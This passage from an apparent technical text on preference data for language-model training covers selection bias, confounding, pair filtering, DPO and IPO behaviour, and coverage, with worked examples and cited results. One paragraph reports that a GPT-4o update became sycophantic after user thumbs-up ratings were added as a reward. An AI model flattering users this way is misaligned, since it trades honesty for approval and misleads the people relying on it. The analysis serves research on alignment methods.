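Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. In the chat example, the true probabilities give 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.574 = 0.60, which is the true share of liked replies. But getting correct estimates is the hardest part of the problem. As with search clicks, the log gives only the product of the two chances, so r = 0.12 and t = 0.5 fit the 6% copy rate as well as the true values do. With these wrong values, an uncopied reply counts as 6.4% liked, and the average is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.064 = 0.12, the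 same wrong r as before. The two losses also have the same form, so swapping the roles of r and t would leave the total unchanged. A chat company could resolve the ambiguity by asking a random sample of users for an explicit rating, which would measure r directly if most of them answered.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues simulated silence in three labelled datasets by converting the labels to good or bad and hiding some of the good ones. They then measured how well each reward model predicted the true labels of held-out responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that the model explains. The doubly robust method combines IPS with predictions for the missing labels, and is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

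| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPS did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did worse on both HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both methods need explicit labels, so they had to adapt them by treating silence as dislike. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though SelectMix, a method for noisy labels, had a smaller average absolute error on two of them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better, giving safe responses to 92.6% of the prompts in HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 83.8% when silence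 counted as dislike and 90.6% for the best alternative.

The simulation was an easier test than a real log. It hid good labels at random, regardless of topic, so the data included many liked responses with no recorded feedback but did not reproduce the difference in feedback between factual questions and chat that motivates the method. The data also had no accidental copies, while ImplicitRM treats every copy as approval.

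In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, OpenAI reported that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this had probably helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The case does not show whether the users who pressed the buttons were unusual or whether users in general like flattery. Only the first would be selection bias, and a record of who saw the buttons but did not press them would help distinguish the two.

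### When users write their own prompts

Product users also choose what to ask, which creates a problem even if every user votes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem using causal inference. They treat the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the verdict as the outcome, and ask what verdict a given user would have reached on a comparison that went to someone else.

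In one example, doctors ask about specialised topics, get responses full of jargon, and like them. Other users ask simpler questions and might dislike the same jargon. Medical expertise is a confounder because it influences both what users compare and which response they prefer. A reward model trained without data on who voted may learn that jargon suits specialised topics rather than doctors.

Knowing each user's background helps only if every kind of user has some chance of judging every kind of comparison, a condition called overlap. No pool contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that each kind of user have some chance of judging every combination of text features, such as topic, tone and length.

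Anthropic's HH-RLHF pool has two parts. In one, labellers asked for help and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which response was less harmful. The pool therefore contains no judgements of helpfulness for the provocative prompts and none of harmlessness for the ordinary ones.

Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the judge's goal matched the type of prompt in training. They tested three reward model designs, all of which received the goal as an input. The second had a separate output for each goal, and the third also had an adversarial penalty that discouraged internal features that reveal the goal. The table gives accuracy on mismatched combinations, where guessing would score 50%.

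| Goal matches prompt type in training | Basic model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no overlap, the more elaborate designs did not help. When a tenth of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched, the design with the penalty gained more than five points. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because all three models scored between 64% and 68% on the matched combinations when trained with no overlap. The results are also optimistic, since product logs rarely contain the user's goal. To fill that gap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices and assigning prompts to judges at random where possible.

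Features of the responses can also be correlated. In a second experiment, they used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then varied the correlation, across training pairs, between the difference in truthfulness and the difference in instruction-following. In each test pair, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these test pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. On pairs like those in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole.

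When two qualities are strongly correlated, few training pairs show how much each one is worth, because the same response is usually better on both. If the differences between paired responses on the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which each response is better on one quality is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% with no correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

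### Discarding records after labelling

Builders often remove close comparisons, hoping for cleaner data. Suppose three judges compare two responses whose rewards differ by 1, so each judge prefers the better one with probability 0.73. If the builders keep only unanimous verdicts, 41% of such comparisons survive, and the better response wins 95% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 95% win rate implies a reward difference of 3, so the filter has tripled the apparent gap, and someone who receives only the filtered file cannot detect this.

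UltraFeedback exists in versions with different filters. Each prompt has four responses, which form six pairs, for a total of 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on 340,025 of them, and the missing 11% are probably ties. For DPO, people often use a version with one pair per prompt, which takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Each comparison with the highest-scoring response has a one-in-three chance of inclusion, while comparisons among the other three are never included. Even when all four responses are excellent, the second-best can appear only as rejected. If the file still includes all four scores, an analyst can rebuild the missing pairs.

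### What the existing pools allow

Outsiders can reconstruct much more of this for some older pools than for others. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the models behind several of them. It reports that most HH-RLHF responses came from a single 52-billion-parameter model, and that those in PKU-SafeRLHF came from several sizes of Alpaca, an early open chat model. It also reports that the responses in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and can vote for one, came from 20 models.

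| Pool | Who judged | Can an outsider compute propensities? |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Hired labellers, who also wrote the prompts | No, because the main model is not public |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who chose to vote | Not for closed models such as GPT-4, and the chance of voting is unknown |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators | Only with the exact models and sampling settings |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Yes for the choice of models, but not for responses from the commercial ones |
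| ActiveUltraFeedback, random pairs | Qwen 3 235B | Yes, with the system prompts and sampling settings |
| ActiveUltraFeedback, DRTS pairs | Qwen 3 235B | Only with the saved reward bounds as well |

The random version of ActiveUltraFeedback comes closest to having a complete record, because all 30 models have public weights and pairs are chosen at random.

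## Working out what the training loss will learn

Once an analyst knows how often each comparison appears in a pool, the next step is to work out how those frequencies will affect the trained model. With DPO, they have no effect on the final policy if four conditions hold:

- The judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The data is unlimited.
- The policy can give any probability to any response.
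- The comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through a chain.

Real training never meets all four conditions exactly. When one fails, the logging policy can change which response the model prefers, even if every recorded judgement is sound.

### When the logging policy cancels

With unlimited data, the DPO loss for one prompt is

L = sum over pairs of w_ij · [ −P_ij · log σ(d_ij) − (1 − P_ij) · log(1 − σ(d_ij)) ]

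Here w_ij is the share of comparisons that are between responses i and j, P_ij is the chance that i wins, and d_ij is the implicit reward of i minus that of j. Only w_ij depends on the logging policy.

The bracket for each pair is smallest when σ(d_ij) = P_ij. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), so every bracket is minimised by π⋆, the ideal policy from the first section, whose implicit rewards differ by the true amounts. Changing the weights doesn't move the minimum, because the same policy minimises every bracket. Chen and colleagues call this result fragile because it depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

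The frequencies still affect precision. In the example with four responses, 10,000 comparisons include about 3,600 of A with B but only 600 of B with C. The standard error of a reward difference estimated from n direct comparisons is about 1/√(n · P(1 − P)), which gives 0.04 for A and B and 0.09 for B and C. More data shrinks both errors towards zero but adds no comparisons with D.

### When the policy cannot fit every comparison

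A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set each response's probability separately. Raising one response raises or lowers others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true rewards that the model can represent, where the number of comparisons of each pair determines what counts as close:

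minimise: sum over pairs of n_ij · KL( P_ij ‖ σ(d_ij) )

If the model can represent the true rewards, the sum is zero at that point whatever the counts n_ij are. Otherwise the model has to get some comparisons wrong, and the counts determine which ones.

Their example has three responses, here called E, F and G, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Increasing θ makes E more likely and F less likely, so the policy cannot make both more likely than G.

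Gopalan and colleagues consider pools in which one pair dominates. The table gives the result for β = 1 and unlimited data. Where one pair makes up 90% of the comparisons, the other two pairs make up 5% each.

| Pool | θ after training | E (reward 2) | F (reward 3) | G (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 90% E against G | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
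| Equal shares | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 90% E against F | −0.49 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| 90% F against G | −1.55 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Best θ for the KL-penalised objective | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

In the first pool, most records show E beating G. The policy can fit them only by increasing θ, which halves the probability of F, the best response. Training therefore makes the model worse, even though the judgements are correct and unlimited and the pool includes every pair. Training on the last pool overshoots in the other direction, gaining reward by moving the policy further from the reference policy than the objective allows.

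Ordinary RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model can score each response separately. Such a model learns the rewards 2, 3 and 1 from any of these pools. The second stage then maximises the true objective, and because θ = 0 is one of the available solutions, the average reward cannot end lower than it started.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, δ. The loss uses d_ij + δ_i − δ_j in place of d_ij, so these offsets can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. Left unrestricted, they could absorb all of it and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore require that

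average over responses from π_ref of δ(y) · ∇ log π_ref(y) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The offsets, taken together, must not favour moving the parameters in any direction.

In the example, this condition forces E and F to have the same offset, c, and leaves G's offset free. Only reward differences matter, so the true rewards of E, F and G can be written as 1, 2 and 0. Fitting them requires θ + c = 1 and −θ + c = 2, which gives θ = −0.5 for any mix of comparisons. The average reward rises to 2.20. The best θ is about −1, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as needed. Its derivation uses approximations that are accurate when β is large.

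In experiments on real models, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when they trained only a small part of a model, where the theory predicts more trouble. But these experiments compared losses on the same data without varying how often each pair appeared, so the evidence that pair counts can reverse a preference comes from the small example.

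### When the pool defines the goal

Judgements that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model also make the result depend on the pool, even when the policy can represent any distribution over answers. In the earlier cycle of three answers, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each in two thirds of comparisons. Suppose 45% of the comparisons in the pool are between 1 and 2, 45% are between 2 and 3, and 10% are between 3 and 1. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, DPO learns to give answer 1 with probability 46% and answer 3 with probability 22%. Making a different pair rare would make a different answer the most likely.

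Identity preference optimization (IPO), the loss that Tang and colleagues used in their experiments, does not assume hidden rewards. Its objective, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets it out, is

maximise: (chance that a response from π beats a response from μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The logging policy is now part of the goal. Write w(y) for the win rate of response y against responses drawn from μ. The best policy is

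π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( w(y)/β )

This has the same form as π⋆, with the win rate in place of the reward. For each record, the training loss, which contains no win rates, subtracts the rejected response's log-ratio log(π/π_ref) from the chosen response's and penalises the squared difference between the result and 1/(2β).

If a pool has two responses and the first wins 80% of the time, the target for the gap is 1/(2β) in 80% of the records and −1/(2β) in the other 20%. The squared error is smallest when the gap is 0.6/(2β), or 0.3/β. The two responses' win rates against the pool also differ by 0.3, however often each one appears. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives the general rule that the fitted gap between any two responses is the difference in their win rates divided by β. With three or more responses, that difference depends on the opponents.

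In the four-response example, responses C and D have rewards of 2 and 3. Against a pool that is almost all A, which has a reward of 0, C wins 88% of the time and D wins 95%. With β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of D over C by exp(0.07/0.1), or about 2. Against a pool that is almost all D, C wins 27% of the time and D wins 50%, so the factor is about 10. Weak opponents usually lose to any good response, so they provide little information about which good response is better.

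Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. Under certain conditions on the preferences, moving the pool towards better responses always widens the gaps that IPO learns. The model then separates good responses from each other more sharply, but its output becomes less varied.

In this example the pool changes only the size of the gaps, and D stays ahead of C. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps the right order for any pool that includes every response, if preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that if i is better than j and j is better than k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition.

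Without strong transitivity, the order of the answers can change with the mix in the pool. Suppose a careful answer beats both a fluent answer and a weak one 55% of the time, while the fluent answer beats the weak one 95% of the time. In a pool with 40% careful, 40% fluent and 20% weak answers, the careful answer has a win rate of 53% and the fluent one 57%. IPO therefore favours the fluent answer, even though it usually loses to the careful one. If only 5% of the pool is weak, with 45% careful and 50% fluent, the careful answer leads by 53% to 50%.

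Chen and colleagues show that, for some consistent sets of preferences, the choice of pool can rank the best response anywhere except last. They also show that if one response beats every other, some pool will rank it first. Such a pool contains more of the better responses, but designing it requires knowing something about the preferences it is meant to reveal.

### When chosen and rejected responses have different sources

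Some builders label responses as chosen or rejected by their source instead of using a judge. The Olmo 3 recipe, for example, takes chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a small one. We can calculate what DPO learns from such a pool. Let π_c and π_r be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and assume that, for a given prompt, builders draw the two responses independently.

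For two responses y and y′, a record with y chosen and y′ rejected has probability π_c(y) · π_r(y′). The reverse record has probability π_c(y′) · π_r(y). Among records that contain both, the share in which y is the chosen one is

π_c(y) · π_r(y′) / [ π_c(y) · π_r(y′) + π_c(y′) · π_r(y) ] = σ( log( π_c(y)/π_r(y) ) − log( π_c(y′)/π_r(y′) ) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(π_c/π_r) as the reward. DPO recovers Bradley–Terry rewards, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy it ends at

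π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x) )^(1/β)

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove this result by a different route in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. The result doesn't include any judge's opinion. The model learns whatever distinguishes the two sources, which helps only to the extent that those differences are improvements. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and β is 1, the formula reduces to π_c, so DPO copies the source of the chosen responses.

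Suppose 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones use bulleted lists, and the sources differ in no other way. The density ratio is 9 for a response with a list and 1/9 for one without. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a list by 81, so a model that used lists 10% of the time will use them 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is 81 to the tenth power, or about 10¹⁹. Real training stops well short of that but moves in the same direction, whether or not lists make the responses better.

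The independence assumption suits pools with fixed roles. It fails when a judge compares two responses, because the verdict depends on both, so the density ratio is only an approximation for judged pairs. In the four-response example, the formula would give reward gaps of 0.91 between A and B and 0.90 between B and C, while DPO on the actual pairs recovers the true gap of 1 in both cases.

*More is Less* tested what happens to safety when the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. Wang and colleagues took six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and built pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts. In some pools, the chosen response always came from an outside source and the rejected one from the target model itself. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst of several candidates.

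With general prompts, each model's average score on five benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points across the seven methods. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with safety prompts and gave each model 100 harmful requests. The table averages their results over the six models. The third column gives the share of responses that received GPT-4o's highest harmfulness rating. The last column gives the share that a keyword test counted as successful attacks because they contained no standard refusal phrase.

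| Chosen response | Rejected response | Rated most harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, from the original dataset | Target model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's | Target model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's | Target model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 63% |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 36% |
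| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best of the target model's own | Worst of the target model's own | 14% | 54% |

All three pools with fixed roles gave poor results. In the pool with GPT-4o's responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which suggests that the models had learned an easy way to distinguish the two sources.

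Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. Its scores for the two groups hardly overlapped on the GPT-4o pool but overlapped much more on the pool of the model's own responses. Across all the models and pools, safety was best when the classifier did moderately well. If the classifier fails completely, the pool may contain no clear safety signal. Anyone with a preference dataset can run the same check before training.

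The researchers could not find out which features the models had learned. In one pool with fixed roles, 51% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 49% after matching the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after matching the responses' relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so none of these is clearly an improvement.

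The pools in this comparison also differ in how they were labelled, as well as in source. No judge checked that the chosen response was safer in the pools with fixed roles, while a reward model did so for the best performers. Comparing only the pools that a reward model labelled is a fairer test of mixing sources. Among those pools, the model's own responses gave the fewest harmful outputs for all six models, but on the keyword test the pool from eleven models did at least as well for every model and better for five. The case against fixed roles is therefore stronger than the case against drawing candidates from several models.

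### When scores decide the pairs

A common recipe is to generate n responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and keep the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The resulting data doesn't fit the likelihood behind DPO for two reasons. The recipe discards comparisons that involve the middling responses, and it makes the preference labels deterministic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a slightly worse response sometimes wins. If the response with the higher score always wins, the observed win rate is 100%, which requires an infinite reward difference under the model.

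*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that if every logged response has some chance of winning, the best DPO policy gives each one a positive probability wherever the reference policy does. But if a response can only lose, DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing that response's probability towards zero. A larger β slows this down but doesn't limit how far the probability can fall. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this as overfitting that weakens the effect of the KL penalty.

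IPO was designed with this problem in mind, and its target gap of 1/(2β) is finite even when one response always wins. However, as *Preference as Reward* points out, both losses control only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can still move far from their starting values together.

The density-ratio formula gives a rough idea of how much harder this recipe pushes. Let q be the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. The best of n has density n · q^(n−1) at that point and the worst has density n · (1 − q)^(n−1), so the ratio is

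π_c / π_r = ( q / (1 − q) )^(n−1)

For a response at the 90th percentile, the ratio is 9 if builders score one random pair and 9⁵, or 59,049, if they keep the best and worst of six. Keeping the best and worst of six is therefore like dividing β by five. These figures are approximate because the best and worst of one batch are not independent.

Stronger pressure does not reliably give a better model. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) ran DPO on both kinds of pairs. They generated six responses per prompt from the starting model and kept either the best and worst or a random two, ranked by the same reward model. They did this with and without first training the model to imitate the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the reward model's average score for new responses, before and after correcting for its preference for long ones.

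| Model | Imitation first? | Score, best and worst | Score, random pair | Length-corrected, best and worst | Length-corrected, random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No | 0.1761 | 0.1804 | 0.1706 | 0.1716 |
| Llama 8B | Yes | 0.1904 | 0.1907 | 0.1903 | 0.1922 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.1820 | 0.1810 | 0.1777 | 0.1795 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 0.1891 | 0.1883 | 0.1856 | 0.1879 |

On the plain score, random pairs did better for Llama and slightly worse for Mistral. After the length correction, they did better in all four cases. The untrained models scored 0.1519 and 0.1598. Most of the differences are small, and Matrenok and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so some may be noise. The higher-scoring response also always won in the random pairs, so the results bear on how extreme the pairs should be but do not test whether verdicts should be noisy.

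### How much the chosen responses matter

Pan and colleagues argue that what DPO learns depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. To test this, they used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality tiers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of tiers and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length.

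On UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the rejected response from the high tier to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The untrained model won 12.7% of the time. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and used worse rejected ones to widen the quality gap, which gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

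Another of their comparisons is less clear. They improved the chosen responses while holding the quality gap constant, and gained 7.1 to 8.7 points. But a constant gap means the rejected responses improved too, so the gain could come from better data on both sides.

Their own formula also does not make the chosen responses more important than the rejected ones, because it depends only on the ratio π_c/π_r. Pan and colleagues point out that two rejected distributions can lead to similar policies even if they differ greatly where chosen responses are rare. But where chosen responses are common, the rejected ones matter just as much. If 90% of the rejected responses in the earlier example also used bulleted lists, the factor of 81 would fall to 1, and DPO would learn nothing about lists.

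The claim is therefore best supported for general conversation, when a reward model has ranked both responses. It is a poor guide to safety. In *More is Less*, models trained with chosen responses from GPT-4o or larger models were far more likely to comply with harmful requests than models trained with the best of their own responses. Even in Pan and colleagues' experiments, DPO on the smaller of the two prompt sets made the model worse at following precise instructions in every combination, including those whose chosen responses were best.

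## Checking what the pool does not cover

The pool provides no direct evidence about responses outside it. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of a model's output the pool leaves out and how training will affect that part.

### Support and coverage

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. By the definition of Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, the logging policy μ has full support for a policy π if μ(y | x) is above zero wherever π(y | x) is. When it falls short, they measure the gap with the support divergence:

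D(π | μ) = average over prompts of ( sum of π(y | x) over all y with μ(y | x) = 0 )

The support divergence is the share of π's output that could never have entered the pool. In the example with four responses, only D is missing, so it is 0.10 for the reference policy and 0.427 for the ideal policy.

Support depends only on whether a response has nonzero probability under μ. Coverage also depends on how rare the response is, through the density ratio π/μ. For the ideal policy, this ratio is 0.14 for A, 0.58 for B, 3.1 for C and infinite for D.

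Song and colleagues define two coverage conditions, assuming that the reference policy generated the pool. Under global coverage, one constant limits the ratio for every possible policy:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for all π, x and y

For any response y, some policy always gives y, so C_glo must be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. If the reference policy had generated the pool in the example, C_glo would be 10, because D has a probability of 0.10. For a language model, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C_glo would be at least about 10³⁰.

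Local coverage requires a limit on the probability ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Its constant, C_loc, is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. A policy can give a response 1% probability when the reference policy gives it 2 × 10⁻²⁴, and still have a divergence of only about 0.5. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C_loc is reasonably small.

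### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues prove with a counterexample that DPO can fail without global coverage. There are three responses, and the reference policy gives the third a probability of zero, so it never enters the pool. The ideal probabilities of the first two therefore add up to 1. Now take a policy whose implicit reward is too low by the same small amount, e, for both logged responses:

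π(y₁) = π⋆(y₁) · exp(−e/β) and π(y₂) = π⋆(y₂) · exp(−e/β)

These probabilities add up to exp(−e/β), which is less than 1, so the rest must go to the third response. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the rest is 9.5%. The third response's reference probability is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

The DPO loss does not reveal this. Both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount, so their difference is correct, and it would still be correct if the third response made up 90% of the output. The IPO loss has the same problem because it also constrains only the ratio between the first two probabilities.

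Gopalan and colleagues doubt that DPO would produce such a policy. The proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training from the reference policy leads to one. Also, the penalty is infinite only if the reference policy gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave it a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the trained policy gave it 10%, the response would add about 4.4 to the KL divergence. With β = 0.1, the resulting penalty in the objective is only 0.44. The greater danger is that the response could be very bad, since nobody has judged it.

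Two bounds make the comparison with RLHF precise. Write J for the KL-penalised objective and ε for the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses like those in the pool. Up to constant factors,

DPO: J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ C_glo · √ε

RLHF: J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ C_loc · √ε

The proofs follow the same steps. The shortfall depends on reward errors for responses that the ideal and trained policies give, while ε measures errors on the pool's responses. If neither policy gives any response more than C times as often as the pool's source does, the average squared error for pairs with one response from each policy is at most C² times the average for pairs from the pool, so the root-mean-square error is at most C times as large.

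RLHF needs only the local constant because it cannot move arbitrarily far from the reference policy. Engineers usually clip or normalise a reward model's scores, which keeps them between some −R and R. The best policy for those scores is π_ref · exp(score/β)/Z, so its log-ratio to the reference policy is at most 2R/β, and so is its KL divergence. RLHF enforces this by estimating the divergence on fresh samples, which include any unlogged response that the policy has started to give. DPO has no such limit, since its implicit reward can grow freely on responses that appear in no record. (HyPO, a method from the same paper, adds the missing penalty to DPO.)

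The guarantee for RLHF is weak when β is small, because the same calculation allows a density ratio of up to exp(2R/β). If scores lie between −1.5 and 1.5 (R = 1.5), this bound is about 20 for β = 1 but about 10¹³ for β = 0.1.

It also depends on the reference policy having generated the pool, which is often untrue. The ratio that matters is then

π/μ = (π/π_ref) · (π_ref/μ)

and the KL penalty controls only the first factor. In the four-response example, the second factor is infinite for D, so everything depends on the reward model's guess. Suppose it scores A, B and C correctly. If it gives D a score of 1 instead of the true 3, the best policy for those scores gives D 9% of the time. If it gives D a score of 6, the figure is 94%. Both guesses are bounded, and the KL penalty is in force both times.

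Gopalan and colleagues point out that global coverage is not sufficient either. In their example with responses E, F and G, the reference policy produces each one a third of the time, so C_glo is only 3, yet DPO can still lower the average reward. This is consistent with the DPO bound, which also depends on ε. Coverage limits how much a reward error can grow, but a policy that cannot represent the true rewards has a large error from the start. In the pool where 90% of comparisons were between E and G, √ε is about 1.1 after allowing for a constant shift. The bound is then about 3.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of rewards.

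### What happens to the missing response

We can work out exactly what DPO does with D in a simple case. Suppose the policy has one free parameter, a logit, for each response, and gives each response a probability proportional to exp(logit). We train it by plain gradient descent from the reference policy, with β = 1 and unlimited comparisons of A, B and C.

Each record raises the logit of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount. D's logit therefore never changes, and the sum of the other three stays constant. Training ends when the implicit rewards of A, B and C differ by the true amounts, which requires their logits to change by −1, 0 and +1, respectively.

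| Response | Reference policy | Change in logit | Reference × exp(change) | After DPO | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −1 | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.275 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.20 | +1 | 0.544 | 0.498 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.427 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.091, so D's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.092, even though the ideal is 0.427. The average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.55, compared with 2.08 for the ideal policy. DPO in effect gives D a reward of 1, the average of the other three, and would do the same if D's true reward were −10.

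Pan and colleagues state a theorem that each step of DPO leaves the probability of a response outside the pool exactly unchanged. Their proof lets the log-ratio of each response move independently, but probabilities must add up to one. In the example, the theorem holds for D's logit but not for its probability. D's probability can also rise. If the reference policy gave A 80% of the time, B and C 5% each and D 10%, the same changes in the logits would raise D to 17%, because A would lose so much probability. The theorem's practical conclusion still holds, since nothing in the loss raises the probability of a missing response because it is good.

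### Extrapolating from shared features

Real language models use the same parameters for all responses. Many DPO pools contain a single pair per prompt, so they omit nearly every possible response to that prompt, and training relies on features that responses share.

Song and colleagues show how this can work. Suppose three answers to a question contain no worked examples, some, and many. Their feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst, but its conclusion requires the order used here.) The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and the pool contains only comparisons between the first two.

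Based on the comparisons, the second answer's reward is 4.5 higher than the first's. If the implicit reward must be linear in the features, the third answer's reward has to be another 4.5 higher. With β = 1, the policy trained with DPO gives the third answer 98.9% of the time, the second 1.1% and the first 0.01%. Both logged answers have correctly become much less likely.

The same reasoning can fail badly. Suppose many worked examples overwhelm the reader, so the third answer's true reward is 2. The comparisons between the first two answers don't change, so neither does the trained policy. It still gives the third answer almost every time, and nothing in the pool shows that this answer is poor.

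When rewards are linear, Song and colleagues replace the density ratio with a measure of how unusual a response's features are:

score(y) = φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y)

Here φ(y) is the feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the pool. The pool's average score always equals the number of features, which is 2 in this example. If the first two answers appear equally often, each scores 2. The third scores 10, which is high but finite, whereas its density ratio would be infinite.

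They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features and drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50. Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the pool, while the preferred responses became less likely on average. In another run, 500 responses shared no features and the pool covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the half outside the pool, although it had no information about the quality of those responses. With independent logits, plain gradient descent from equal probabilities would have lowered that average, so the rise probably depends on the optimiser or the starting point.

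### When chosen responses become less likely

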